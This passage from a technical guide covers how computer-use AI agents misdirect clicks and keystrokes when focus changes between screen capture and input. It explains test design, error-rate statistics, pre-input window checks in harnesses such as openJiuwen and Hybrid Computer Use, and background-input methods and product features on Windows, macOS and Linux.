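| What happens in the trial | What the agent or harness should do |
|---|---|
| A dialog opens before the capture | Notice the dialog, deal with it and continue |
| A dialog opens between the capture and the input | Block the input and capture the screen again |
| A dialog opens between two inputs planned together | Stop the remaining inputs |
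| The test program refuses a switch of application | Find that the old window is still active before typing |
| A dialog closes without returning the focus | Select the original field again before typing |
| A notification appears in an empty corner without taking focus | Send the input as planned |
| Nothing unusual happens | Send the input as planned |

The last two kinds of trial matter as much as the others because a harness that blocked every input would never type in the wrong window, and only ordinary trials would show that it also blocked correct input.

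The dialog is hard to time because the length of each observation-to-action gap isn't known in advance. One method is to start a timer when the screen is captured, with a random delay between zero and the longest gap seen in practice runs. If the agent's input is ready before the timer ends, the harness cancels the dialog and records an uninterrupted trial. Like real interruptions, the dialog is then more likely to appear during a long gap than a short one.

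A dialog that opens after a random delay will almost never appear in the brief interval between a pre-input check and the input that follows it, so the builder should make some dialogs open as soon as the check has passed. Dialogs that open partway through a series of inputs need a separate trigger. On the 50 OSWorld tasks, GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort averaged 19.1 actions in 5.9 batches, so more than two-thirds of its actions followed another action in the same batch, with no new model decision in between.

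The dialogs should vary in whether they take focus and whether they cover the target, since keystrokes go to the window with focus and clicks go to the window under the pointer. They should also vary in wording and position, and the builder should keep some designs back for the final test. Otherwise the builder may build a harness that recognises only the test dialogs. Every button, including the one that Enter activates, should do something harmless that leaves a record. Restoring a snapshot of the virtual machine after each trial prevents one mistake from affecting the next result.

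### Calculating the rates

The rates depend on whether each input was safe at the moment the harness was due to send it. An input is safe if it would reach the intended control and unsafe if it would reach anything else. The builder determines this from the focus and window records, without relying on the harness's own check. Four rates then describe the result:

- **Misdirected input:** unsafe inputs that the harness sent, divided by all unsafe inputs.
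- **Correct blocking:** unsafe inputs that the harness blocked, divided by all unsafe inputs.
- **False blocking:** safe inputs that the harness blocked, divided by all safe inputs.
- **Recovery:** trials in which the agent went on to complete the original step correctly, divided by all trials in which the harness blocked or misdirected an input.

Suppose a test produces 100 unsafe inputs and 100 safe ones, one in each trial. The harness blocks 92 of the unsafe inputs and 6 of the safe ones, so the rate of misdirected input is 8%, the rate of correct blocking is 92% and the rate of false blocking is 6%. If the agent completes the step after 80 of the 92 correct blocks and 3 of the 8 misdirected inputs, its recovery rates are 87% and 38%. It helps to report these two rates separately because the agent only has to look at the screen again after a block, but may have to undo something after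 a misdirected input.

Safe inputs greatly outnumber unsafe ones in normal use, so a 6% rate of false blocking is more serious than it looks. If 10 of every 1,000 inputs are unsafe, this harness will correctly block about 9 inputs and wrongly block about 59. If each false block adds another 6.5-second gap, the total delay is more than six minutes per 1,000 inputs. A builder may accept that delay for an agent that sends invoices but not for one that sorts photographs.

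The builder should also count misdirected inputs per 1,000 inputs sent during ordinary work, because interruptions are far more common in the deliberate test than in practice. In a trial where the agent notices a dialog in its capture and closes it, the agent never plans an unsafe input. The first two rates exclude these trials, so the builder should report them separately as avoided errors.

A test needs separate results for clicks and keystrokes, and for harmless and harmful outcomes. A click on an empty part of a dialog and a message sent to a customer are both misdirected inputs, but a single error rate that combines them is of little use for deciding whether the agent is safe to deploy.

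### Separating model, harness and runtime faults

When text appears in the wrong place or not at all, the model may have chosen the wrong action, the harness may have mistranslated a correct action, or the runtime (the software that delivers input to the machine) may have delivered it incorrectly. Aggarwal and colleagues devised a way to distinguish these causes using only the controlled application described above.

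They first remove the model and harness from the test and send predefined actions straight to the machine, so any difference between the action and the application's log is a runtime fault. For a focus test, the sequence might click a field, type a known word, switch windows and type a second word. Repeating it with no pause after the switch would show whether the runtime types before the new window is ready.

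Next, testers connect the model and give it a short instruction with an obvious answer, such as clicking a coloured square. They compare the model's response, the action the harness carried out and the input the application received. The fault is in the model if its response is wrong, and in the harness if the response is right but the harness carries out a different action.

These tests found errors in widely used tools. Aggarwal and colleagues assembled 100 predefined actions and ran the 94 that the interface supported five times each. 11 of these actions failed. The runtime typed ">" instead of "<", dropped accented letters and ignored the Enter key on the number pad. It also replaced the name of a shell variable with a file path. After they corrected these faults, all 470 runs passed.

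The harnesses had faults as well. One scrolled up when the command was to scroll down, and typed "F5" as text instead of pressing the key. Another released the Ctrl key before a click that needed it held down, and carried out only the first action when a response contained several. In a log of screenshots, some of these faults could be mistaken for lost focus. A missing letter might seem to have gone to another window, and "F5" in the middle of a document looks like a command sent to the wrong place.

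When a dialog opens during the gap, the input can reach the wrong target even if all three parts work as designed. Recording this as a model error would lead the builder to try to fix the wrong component. The trial needs its own label, such as "target changed before input", because the usual remedy is a pre-input check.

### How many trials are enough

A test with no errors does not show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 - *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

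*p* = 1 - 0.05^(1/*n*)

If an agent passes all 30 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 9.5%. An agent that misdirected nearly one input in ten under the test conditions would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives an approximate bound.

| Trials without an error | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
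| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Thirty clean trials cannot rule out a 9.5% miss rate. The earlier example averaged 0.65 focus changes per task. If each change made the next input unsafe and the harness missed 9.5% of them, the agent would misdirect about one input in every 16 tasks.

In the openJiuwen experiment, Yu and colleagues ran 49 tasks without their window checks. The harness marked 10 as impossible before the agent began to act, and no failure in the other 39 came from a missing check. By the same calculation, the true share of tasks lost to a missing check could be as high as 7.4%, even if those 39 tasks were a random sample of office work.

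One error in 30 trials is an observed rate of 3.3%, but it raises the highest plausible rate to 14.9%. Comparing two versions of a harness takes more trials. A builder needs about 430 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Each trial can be short because it often needs only one capture, one model decision and one input. With a 6.5-second gap and five seconds to reset the machine, 299 trials take just under an hour.

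The formula applies only to independent trials. Running the same dialog over the same spreadsheet 299 times mostly tests one situation. Aggarwal and colleagues' 470 successful runs, for example, covered 94 different actions. Repetition helps find faults that appear only occasionally, but a builder who wants to generalise to new dialogs and applications should count and report the different situations tested.

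## Checking the destination before input is sent

A harness can prevent many of these errors by looking at the desktop once more before it acts. A pre-input check is a test of the live desktop immediately before the harness sends input, and it blocks the input if the target is no longer as expected. The procedure has four steps:

1. When the harness captures the screen, it also records which window is active, which control has focus, and which windows are visible and in what order.
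2. The agent names the target of each action, meaning the window and, if possible, the control inside it.
3. Just before sending the input, the harness reads the live desktop again and compares it with the named target and the earlier record.
4. If they match, the harness sends the input. Otherwise it sends nothing, reports the mismatch and gives the model a new capture.

In the example where "git push" went to a chat window, the agent would have named the terminal as its target. At the third step, the harness would have detected that the chat program was active and withheld the command.

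The target's name must come from the capture that the model used. If the harness fills in whichever window is active at the last moment, the comparison will always succeed. The name must also identify only one window or control. Two terminal windows can have the same title, and Wang and colleagues note that controls can share names, move or disappear, and that an application may replace a control with a new copy. Their interface therefore assigns each window and control a short reference, such as "w3" or "r12", when it reads them, and the agent uses that reference in its actions.

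Coordinates are a weaker way to identify a target, because something else can occupy the same point a moment later. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on web pages that changed between the capture and the action. Agents that clicked at coordinates hit the wrong target when a pop-up or a late advertisement took the intended one's place. Agents that selected a page element often avoided this error, because the action either reached the same element or failed.

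All ten agents still failed at least one kind of test. In one test, the agent was supposed to buy a ticket only if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the screen capture. Checking only the destination would not have prevented the purchase, because the "Buy" button was the right destination.

The harness should make the comparison itself rather than use a second model call to check the screen. Xu estimates that such a call would add about five seconds to each action, and the desktop could change again during that time. Xu's check uses no model and takes less than 0.1 seconds, including about 50 milliseconds for a new screenshot and under 10 milliseconds for the list of windows.

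### Three sources of focus information

A harness can read the state of the desktop from the screenshot, the accessibility tree or the operating system's list of windows, but none of these is sufficient alone.

| Source | Active window | Focused control | What covers the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Only through visual cues | Only through visual cues | Anything visible |
| Accessibility tree | Usually | Usually, if the application reports it | Some dialogs and overlays, often without their order |
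| Window list | Yes | No | Separate windows only |

The screenshot includes everything visible, whichever program drew it. For example, Xu found that GNOME's notification banners appear in screenshots but not in the window list, because the desktop's compositor draws them. However, the only signs of focus in a screenshot are the small and sometimes misleading cues described earlier. A screenshot also can't show a transparent layer that a web page has placed over its own buttons, and the window list omits that layer because it is part of the page.

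The window list is the quickest way to find the active window, but it doesn't cover panes, fields or other contents of a window, and it can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues warn that an application may not respond when their tool requests its windows, so they instruct the agent to treat a missing window's state as unknown rather than closed. A harness that checks only for new entries can also miss a window that a program created earlier and kept hidden. In Xu's tests, such a window was already on the list before it appeared on screen, so the harness needs to compare which windows are visible and how they overlap.

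On Linux desktops that use Wayland, an accurate list of window positions does not ensure that input reaches the intended window. Cua explains in the documentation for its desktop-control tool, Cua Driver, that knowing where a window is does not change which window the compositor sends input to.

Only the accessibility tree identifies the focused control inside a window by role and name, but its quality varies by application. *Tactile* (2026) reports controls with a role but no name, large containers with no useful contents, and outdated entries. Some applications expose thousands of entries, many of them decorative or off screen. According to *ScaleCUA* (2025), some controls in the Mac's System Settings and several other built-in utilities have no entry in the tree.

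Missing names are common in at least one large collection of app screens. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) found that about 43% of the elements that needed a description had none. The figure was 73% for input controls, or 69% if hint text counts as a name. These are upper limits, because the data doesn't distinguish decorative images from meaningful ones. The figures also appear to describe mobile apps, so desktop programs may differ.

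A text box without a name can still have the state "focused". This state shows that a text box will receive the typing, but the harness needs the box's position or a reference from an earlier reading to confirm that it is the right one.

The tree can also omit a value that is visible on screen. Wang and colleagues recorded a task in the image editor GIMP in which an agent typed "Square" into a field. The new text appeared in a screenshot but not in the tree, and the agent continued.

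The harness can identify the active window from the window list, the focused control from the accessibility tree, and anything covering them from the screenshot. If these sources disagree, it should treat the target as unconfirmed and read the desktop again before sending any input.

### Shortening the tree without hiding a dialog

A full accessibility tree can be too long for a small model to use well, so many harnesses shorten it. The shortened version may omit an open dialog, as in the earlier case where LineRetriever left the agent unaware of a consent notice. Takeshita and colleagues' A11y-Compressor separates dialogs from the background before it removes anything. It works in three stages on the flattened tree, which is a plain list of elements.

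The first stage looks for a modal dialog by comparing the current list with the previous one. If more than 30% of the earlier elements in the changeable part of the screen are still in place, the program treats the two captures as the same screen. It allows for scrolling and for shifts of up to 25 pixels. Anything that has newly appeared on that screen may then be a dialog, and a score decides:

- Each new element with a role such as "dialog", "menu" or "listbox" adds 2 points.
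- Each decorative element, such as a label or an image, subtracts 0.5.
- Working controls with names such as "OK", "Cancel" or "Save" add further points.
- A group of six or more new elements adds 1 point, while a group of one or two loses 3 if none has a dialog-like role.

A total of at least 1 counts as a dialog. If a "Save changes?" prompt adds one dialog element, one label and three buttons, the dialog element and label alone give 2 - 0.5 = 1.5, which is enough.

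This comparison doesn't work on the first capture or after the agent moves to a new screen. In those cases the program searches for words such as "cookies", "privacy" and "accept", and groups the matches that lie close together. It immediately accepts a group that forms a wide strip near the top or bottom of the screen, where cookie banners usually appear. It scores other groups on their number of matches, closeness to the centre and the controls they contain, and accepts those that score high enough.

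The second stage removes duplicates and shortens text in both the dialog and the background. If a button and a text label have similar names and nearly the same position, the program keeps the button. It replaces each element's position and size with its centre, which is usually safer to click than a corner. It cuts long paragraphs to the text around a word from the task, or to their first 100 characters if no such word appears. The third stage sorts the elements into labelled regions, such as the menu bar, the main content and the dialog.

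Takeshita and colleagues tested the method on 358 OSWorld tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B, a model small enough to run locally. The agent had two attempts of up to 15 steps at each task, and either could count as a success. The shortened tree used about 22% as many input tokens (the units of text a model processes) as the ordinary flattened one, and the success rate rose from 15.6% to 20.7%. LineRetriever reached 15.1%, and screenshots alone reached 7.0%. In the consent-dialog example, the agent with the new format first tried to close the dialog, then identified that it had to set some switches, and finally confirmed its choices.

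The gain did not extend to work across several applications. On those 93 tasks, the agent succeeded 10.8% of the time with all four forms of observation. Showing an open dialog more clearly may help an agent answer it, but these results give no evidence that it helps the agent switch windows. They also come from a weak agent, and a stronger model may already handle a longer list.

The method may also miss unfamiliar dialogs, because its word lists are in English and Takeshita and colleagues wrote its rules from 145 screens in nine application domains. If a dialog contains a long warning, the method can drop everything after the first 100 characters, including the part that explains what the button will do.

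A builder can avoid some of the risk by shortening only the text the model reads. Wang and colleagues keep the complete records and assign references before they shorten this text. In a Chrome window, this reduced the text from 1,817 to 1,016 tokens while keeping all 53 references. The harness can still search the hidden entries and use them to confirm a target.

The list describes the desktop at the time of the capture, so it can't include a dialog that opens afterwards. The harness still needs to check the destination at the moment of input.

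### Deliver to the named window or report failure

openJiuwen, the Huawei harness described in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, ties each input to a window. The agent names the window by its process (the running program that owns it) and can add a window number. For a click, it gives coordinates within a full-resolution capture of that window, and the harness adds the window's position on the screen. The model therefore doesn't have to convert coordinates from a shrunken screenshot, where a consistent scaling error could move every click.

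The harness then tries to bring the named window to the front and waits for it to become active. If this succeeds, it sends the input. If not, it sends nothing and reports a failure. Yu and colleagues write the rule for a failure as:

¬front(*u*) ⇒ *σ* = failure, *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ

Here *u* is the named window, and front(*u*) is true if the harness can bring it to the front. The mark *σ* shows the model whether the harness carried out the action, and *s* is the state of the machine before and after. The last part means that a refused input changes nothing, but the desktop can still change for other reasons, so the model shouldn't assume that its old capture is still accurate.

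This rule can correct a loss of focus as well as detect one. If a chat window has taken focus from the terminal, the harness brings the terminal forward and types the command there without another decision from the model. On a shared computer, however, the harness also takes focus from a person who has just clicked an email draft, and their next few keystrokes can land in the agent's window.

If a dialog that belongs to the named window already has focus, the harness treats the dialog as the named window and sends the input. Without this exception, an agent that had opened a Save As dialog could not type a file name, because the harness would keep trying to activate the document behind it.

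The same exception can let an error through. Suppose an agent plans to press Enter to start a new paragraph, but the word processor then opens a dialog to confirm replacing a file. The dialog belongs to the right window and has focus, so the harness sends Enter, which may activate the "Replace" button. The published rule doesn't check whether the dialog was already open when the model planned the action.

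An agent can also bypass the rule by not naming a window. The harness then sends the input at screen coordinates without running the check first or taking the usual new capture afterward. Builders who adopt this design should require a window name for any action that types, deletes or submits something. Yu and colleagues' ablation, covered earlier, kept the step that raises the window, so it can't show how many errors the whole rule prevents.

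### Refuse if the desktop has changed

Hybrid Computer Use, by Wang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and two universities, takes a stricter approach. Its interface lets a model work through code, the accessibility tree, or screenshots with mouse and keyboard input, and switch between these methods during a task. Switching adds a risk because an action through one method can invalidate what the model learned through another. For example, an agent might select a menu item through the tree and open a dialog that covers a button it had located in an earlier screenshot.

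The interface has a separate guard for each way of choosing a target on screen. When the agent selects a control by reference, the guard finds that control again in the live tree, confirms its identity and checks whether it can currently perform the requested action. If the control is missing, ambiguous or no longer the same object, the guard rejects the action rather than substituting another control with a similar name.

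When the agent uses coordinates, the guard compares the live desktop with the layout recorded for the last screenshot. It checks:

- the bounds of the desktop;
- the visible top-level windows;
- their stacking order;
- the active window;
- the arrangement of windows at the target point.

Any difference blocks the input, and the interface returns a new screenshot. The agent has to choose its coordinates again.

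An agent can submit several actions in one batch, so the interface repeats the test before each of them. Wang and colleagues' simplified algorithm runs as follows:

1. Take the next action in the batch.
2. If it uses a reference, find the live control *t*. Continue only if *t* exists, has the same identity and can carry out the action.
3. If it uses coordinates, continue only if there is a previous screenshot and its recorded layout equals the live layout.
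4. If the test fails, send neither this action nor any later one. Return new evidence or ask the agent to observe the desktop again.
5. If the test succeeds, carry out the action and go back to step 1.

Suppose an agent sends two clicks together, one on "Export" and one on a toolbar button. The first test succeeds, so the interface clicks "Export", which opens a dialog. The list of visible windows then no longer matches the screenshot, so the interface blocks the second click, which could otherwise have landed on a button in the dialog.

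Wang and colleagues recorded an interface refusing input while GPT-5.4 was working on an OSWorld task in LibreOffice Writer, a word processor. The model submitted a batch of screen actions, but the layout had changed since its last screenshot. The interface rejected the whole batch before sending any input and returned a new screenshot. GPT-5.4 revised its coordinates, and the interface sent seven actions on the second attempt. The agent recovered without having to undo anything, although nobody can tell where the original clicks would have landed.

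Typing has weaker protection. The layout comparison doesn't include the focused control, and according to the tool's description, typed text and key presses "go to the current focus, so click the field first". If the click selects the wrong field in the same window, the layout stays the same and the text goes to that field. An agent can avoid this by sending text to a control's reference, if the application lists the control in its tree.

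The refusals were uncommon in testing. In three runs of 361 OSWorld tasks with GPT-5.4, 88 of 10,783 calls to the accessibility and screen tools (0.8%) ended in "stale" errors, meaning the agent's information was out of date. That is about one error for every 12 attempts at a task. When Wang and colleagues removed the written instructions that explain the interface, the rate was still 0.8% (107 of 14,160 calls), but badly formed requests rose from 1.4% of calls to 17.4%.

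These counts don't show how many misdirected inputs the guards prevented. Some blocked inputs might have reached the right place anyway, and the guards might have let others through to the wrong place. The total includes calls that only read the screen, so the rate per input is probably higher. The tests ran on isolated virtual machines, where few outside programs would have taken focus.

In their ablations, Wang and colleagues removed the accessibility tools, the screen tools and the instructions in turn, but kept the relevant guards in every version. With GPT-5.4, the full interface scored 3.29 points higher than Cua Driver on the same tasks, but the two tools also differ in how they batch actions and report results, so the guards' own contribution remains unknown.

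### What each check catches

The table compares both sets of rules, and no check, for five changes that could happen after a capture. Its entries are derived from the published rules, not from tests. They assume that the agent named the right window when using openJiuwen, and that the dialog in the second row is a separate window.

| What has happened | No check | openJiuwen | Hybrid Computer Use, control chosen by reference | Hybrid Computer Use, click at coordinates |
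|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another application has taken focus | Typing goes to that application | Brings the target window forward and sends, or sends nothing | Sends to the chosen control if it is still available | Blocks |
| The target's own dialog is open | Typing goes to the dialog | Sends, and typing goes to the dialog | Blocks if the control no longer accepts the action | Blocks |
| The wrong pane has focus | Typing goes to the wrong pane | Sends, and typing goes to the wrong pane | Sends to the chosen control | Sends, and the click normally selects the pane under it |
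| A notification covers the target | A click hits the notification | Sends, and a click may hit the notification | May operate the control without a click | Blocks if the notification is in the window list |
| A web page has drawn an overlay | A click hits the overlay | Sends, and a click hits the overlay | May operate the control behind the overlay | Sends, and the click hits the overlay |

When another application takes the focus, openJiuwen can finish the action straight away by taking it back. For actions that use coordinates, Hybrid Computer Use instead refuses to send the input and returns to the model for a new decision. This may take several seconds, but it doesn't interrupt a person who has deliberately switched windows. Taking the focus back is usually better on a dedicated virtual machine, while refusing is safer on someone's own computer.

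If the target's own dialog was in the capture and the agent planned to answer it, the harness should send the input. If the dialog opened after the capture, the harness should block the input and show the dialog to the model. A builder can combine the two designs by recording which of the window's dialogs are open at each capture and applying openJiuwen's exception only to those dialogs.

Neither system's window-level test detects when input is going to the wrong pane within the right window. Before the agent types, the harness needs to read the focused control from the accessibility tree and compare it with the intended one. In a code editor, this would distinguish the source file from the terminal below it. If the editor doesn't expose the two panes separately, the agent can click the terminal first and confirm in a new screenshot that the text cursor has moved there.

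Some notifications do not appear in the window list. The layout comparison published in Hybrid Computer Use would detect a notification listed as a separate window, but would probably miss a GNOME banner. Comparing the pixels around the click point can detect such a banner, as the later discussion of hostile pop-ups explains.

Detecting a web overlay requires a check inside the browser. Jiang and colleagues built such a check from two standard browser features. One detects when the page adds or removes elements or changes their text or attributes, and the other detects when visible elements change size. The program starts recording these changes when it captures the page and continues while the model chooses an action. If it has recorded any change by the time it is about to act, it cancels the action and alerts the user. Otherwise, the action proceeds.

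A rule that cancels the click after any change to the page would detect a subscription box inserted over an article link. It would also cancel the click if a share price changed elsewhere on the page, so an agent could get stuck on a busy news site. A narrower test uses the browser's elementFromPoint function to find which element is on top at the click point, then compares that element with the intended button. This test ignores unrelated changes elsewhere on the page, but it wouldn't detect an increase in a ticket's price.

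The layout guard can also block clicks unnecessarily. Wang and colleagues describe it as comparing all visible windows, so a small window opening in an empty corner would stop a click on the other side of the screen. According to the released version's instructions, a refused click means that the window under the coordinate changed, so that version may allow some of these clicks. The earlier test, with a notification that neither takes focus nor covers the target, would show how a particular harness behaves.

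A practical check can depend on the type of input. Before a click, the harness checks that the right window is on top at the target point and, in a browser, that the right element is too. Before a keystroke, it checks the active window, any dialogs open in it, and the focused control.

### The race that remains

The desktop can still change after the check succeeds but before the input arrives. Programmers call this a "time of check to time of use" error. It occurs because the check and the input are separate operations, and ordinary simulated typing has no command for "type this only if the terminal still has focus".

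Jiang and colleagues report that checking just before the action shortens the exposed period from seconds to around a hundred milliseconds. They add that software outside the browser, which controls the page, can't guarantee that nothing changes between the check and the action. In the earlier example of a 60-action task, gaps that short reduced the chance of a focus change during a gap from 48% to about 1%.

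That calculation leaves out changes the agent itself causes. Suppose it clicks a button that takes 300 milliseconds to open a dialog. If the harness checks the desktop after 50 milliseconds, it finds the old window active and starts typing. The dialog then opens and receives the rest of the text, no matter how quickly the check ran.

After a click, the harness needs to wait for the expected result before it checks the destination. Hybrid Computer Use lets an agent add a wait step to a batch of accessibility actions, for example to wait until a window named "Export" opens. If the window doesn't open in time, the later actions don't run. For screen actions, Wang and colleagues tell the agent to end the batch after any action that may open, close or move a window.

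If the harness checks the focus only before the first character, longer text leaves more time for the focus to change during typing. At 100 characters a second, a 300-character message takes three seconds. A harness can limit the damage by sending the text in groups of 20 characters and checking the focus before each group, so that at most about 20 characters go to the wrong place if the focus changes. Enter should have a separate check because it may send the message or activate a button.

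Pasting the whole message at once shortens the time during which input can go to the wrong window, but an error then puts all of the text there. Pasting may still be the better choice for a long passage in a document that the agent can easily correct. Even a few misplaced characters of a password could matter, so the harness should send a password directly to a specific field if the application allows it.

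A late response from the operating system can cause a similar problem. If the harness requests that a window become active and then stops waiting, the request may still take effect and move the focus while the agent is doing something else. When Hybrid Computer Use can't rule this out, it stops controlling the desktop instead of repeating the action.

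## Sending input to a named window without taking focus

The checks described so far protect ordinary input, which follows the focus or the pointer. A harness can instead send background input, addressed to a particular window or control, without making that window active. If an agent sets the value of a spreadsheet cell this way, a chat window that has just taken focus can't receive the number, no matter how long the observation-to-action gap was. The person at the computer can also keep using the mouse and keyboard.

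The drawback is that the receiving program has to accept such input, and many programs accept only some of it.

### Operating a control through the accessibility system

Screen-reader users need to operate programs as well as read them, so the accessibility tree also lists what each control can do. A harness finds the control and requests an action, such as pressing a button or replacing the text in a field. Windows offers this through UI Automation, macOS through its Accessibility API, and Linux desktops through AT-SPI. The harness sends no click or keystroke, so the action can work even when another window covers the control.

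This method fails when a program exposes nothing the agent can act on. Cua lists drawing canvases, games, remote desktops and some web pages as common cases. It can also fail when a program lists a control but doesn't offer the operation the agent needs.

An action can also appear to succeed without doing anything. Wang and colleagues point out that AT-SPI reports that an action was invoked, not that it made the intended change. Reading the field afterwards doesn't always reveal the failure. Cua warns that web content and programs built with Electron, a toolkit based on the Chromium browser engine, can return a new value that they never applied. An agent might set a delivery date, read the same date back, and submit a form that still holds the old one.

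In *Inside macOS window internals*, an account of how Cua Driver came about, Bonacci (2026) reports that an Electron program's accessibility tree stops updating while another window covers the program. A harness working in the background could therefore read an old state, unless it keeps the tree current with the undocumented Apple function that Bonacci identified.

### Posting clicks and keystrokes to one program

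If a control has no usable action, the harness can create a mouse or keyboard event and post it to one program or window, regardless of which window is active. The program still determines which of its fields receives a keystroke, so the text can still go to a dialog or the wrong pane inside that program. Before typing into a browser or Electron field, Cua Driver can post a click to it to focus it within the program.

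Bonacci tried three ways of clicking a button on a Mac:

1. An ordinary system-wide event clicked the button but also moved the person's pointer to it.
2. An event posted to one process left the pointer alone and worked in other programs, but Chrome silently discarded clicks on web pages because they lacked details that a real mouse click carries.
3. Activating the window, clicking and switching back worked everywhere, but took the focus away from the person.

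Bonacci eventually got background clicks to work in Chrome through SkyLight, a private Apple framework. Apple doesn't document it, so a macOS update could break the method without warning. Keystrokes were easier because the ordinary call for posting an event to one process worked.

Some programs ignore posted events or misread them. According to Cua's *Troubleshoot*, clicks posted to Blender, Unity and most native games do nothing and return no error. On a Mac, a right-click posted to a web page in Chrome or Edge arrives as a left-click. An agent trying to copy a link's address from the right-click menu would open the link instead.

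### Limits on each system

The limits below come from Cua's *Platform support* and its troubleshooting page. They describe what one tool could do in late 2026, so another tool may have fewer limits on some systems.

| System | Accessibility actions | Posted clicks and keystrokes | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | UI Automation | Messages to a chosen window | Programs with administrator rights; some gestures in Chromium browsers |
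| macOS | Accessibility API | Events to a chosen process, partly through undocumented functions | Canvas programs, games and minimised windows |
| Linux with X11 | AT-SPI | Events to a chosen window | Some interface toolkits reject artificial events |
| Linux with Wayland | AT-SPI | Generally unavailable | The compositor sends keystrokes only to the focused window |

On Windows, an ordinary program can't send input to one that runs with higher privileges. If an installer runs as administrator, an agent without those rights can't press its buttons, in the background or in the foreground. The driver also has to run in the logged-in user's session. A copy started over SSH may run in a separate system session and find no windows.

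On a Mac, the user must grant permission for accessibility control and screen recording. Pressing Return, Space or Tab in a minimised window has no effect, so the agent has to set the field's value or activate the confirm button directly. If a window built with SwiftUI, Apple's newer interface toolkit, is on another virtual desktop, macOS removes the detail from its accessibility tree. Windows built with the older AppKit toolkit don't have this problem.

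Wayland is the most restrictive because it doesn't let ordinary programs send raw input to a window that is covered and out of focus. Accessibility actions still work if the target program supports them. On the GNOME, KDE and Sway desktops, Cua Driver types in the background only if the field accepts text through AT-SPI. A builder can sometimes avoid the restriction by running the target program under XWayland, a compatibility layer for X11 software.

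An experimental plugin for Hyprland, another Wayland compositor, gives agents their own virtual pointers and keyboards, but these don't work with every program. Programs built with the Qt 6 toolkit accept an agent's clicks but not its keystrokes, because Qt sends keystrokes only to the user's active window. Chromium and Electron windows respond only to the user's own pointer and keyboard.

### Working without the screen

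Many tasks don't need a window. The harness could have run the earlier "git push" command in its own shell, where it couldn't have gone to the wrong window, and read the result directly.

Desktop programs often have a similar route. Many Mac applications accept commands through AppleScript, Apple's scripting language, or come with command-line tools. An agent could complete many tasks on a Mac with a script alone, so Wang and colleagues compared desktop-control tools on 28 tasks that required the graphical interface.

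An agent that uses code can't type into the wrong window, but it may change the wrong copy of the data. Wang and colleagues warn in their instructions to agents that an application with a document open keeps its own copy and overwrites the file when it saves. If an agent writes new sales figures into a spreadsheet file while the spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice, the next save can erase them. The agent should make the change in the open application, or save and close the document first. A running program can overwrite a settings file in the same way.

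For websites, the agent needs the browser session where the user is already signed in, since a second browser would lack the login and cookies. Cua Driver can act on page elements through Chrome's debugging interface without giving the browser focus. On a Mac, this works even in inactive tabs. On Linux with X11, browser dialogs still need the foreground. Cua Driver doesn't offer this method for Safari or Firefox.

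### Cua Driver's "best-effort background" policy

Wang and colleagues use the phrase "best-effort background" for the policy of Cua Driver, which combines these methods. For each action in the background, the agent names a window and either a control or a point in that window's screenshot. If the name is ambiguous, the driver sends nothing. Otherwise the agent works through up to four methods:

1. Operate the control through the accessibility system.
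2. Post a click or keystroke to the window.
3. If the target is a web page, act on the page through the browser tools.
4. Bring the window to the front, send the input and restore the previous application.

The driver labels each result as confirmed, unverifiable, partial, refused or probably without effect, and returns the next method to try if there is one. It can confirm only accessibility actions, because it can read their results from the accessibility tree. The agent has to request foreground input separately for each action, so one button that needs it doesn't put the whole task in the foreground.

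For programs with no useful tree, an optional extension finds text, icons and controls in a screenshot. Cua measured this as taking about 2 to 2.5 seconds on macOS, 3.5 to 4 on Linux and 8 to 9 on Windows. On Windows, that could more than double the 6.5-second average gap that Xu measured. The driver accepts each capture for only one action and rejects it after 60 seconds, but a dialog can open well before then.

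Cua lists a background action as supported only if the receiving program changed as intended and the focus, stacking order, pointer and foreground application all stayed the same. Builders can use the same test on their own tools, since an action that succeeds by briefly taking focus would otherwise pass as background input.

### Background modes in current products

In April 2026, OpenAI's Codex app began letting agents use Mac applications in the background. MacStories' *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature* described several agents working with their own cursors, without bringing applications to the front. OpenAI added Windows support the following month, but there Codex ran only on the active desktop. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* (2026) reported that it could not work in the background of a session someone was using.

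An agent with its own cursor still shares each application with the user. OpenAI's *Use your computer with Codex* advises against running two tasks in the same application, because Codex then has more trouble keeping track of the current window and its state. It also advises users to assign Codex a different browser if they want to keep browsing, and to cancel a task if Codex starts interacting with the wrong window.

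Anthropic followed in September 2026. The feature launched as a beta for Mac users on two paid plans, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* now describes it as the default on macOS 15 or later. Claude first looks for a connector (a direct link to a service such as Gmail), then tries a browser, and uses the desktop only if neither works.

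On the desktop, Claude works in background windows and leaves the pointer and keyboard to the user. It generally waits if the user is typing. It asks for permission the first time a task needs the full screen in a session, but not after that, so a later takeover could surprise someone who had paused mid-sentence. A "Full control" setting lets Claude take over the screen while it works.

The command-line version instead hides other applications while Claude works and allows only one session to control the computer at a time, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Hiding windows keeps them from receiving stray clicks, but it also prevents the user from working in them.

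Both companies restrict what their agents can do in terminals, where a misdirected command could do serious damage. OpenAI's feature can't operate terminal applications. Anthropic's *Desktop application* lets Claude click and scroll in terminals and code editors but not type in them, and directs it to run commands through a shell instead.

Another approach is to give the agent its own desktop. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes an initial preview in which an agent works in a separate Windows session that runs alongside the user's. The agent can use ordinary clicks and keystrokes there without competing with the user for focus. Programs the agent runs can still open dialogs that take focus inside that session, so it needs the same checks as an agent on a virtual machine.

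### Choosing between background and foreground

Background input is safer when a person is using the same computer as the agent. If the person clicks on an email draft, the agent's text doesn't go there, and the agent doesn't interrupt the person's writing. The two can still interfere with each other if they use the same program. They also normally share one clipboard, so an agent that copies a table may replace the paragraph the person was about to paste.

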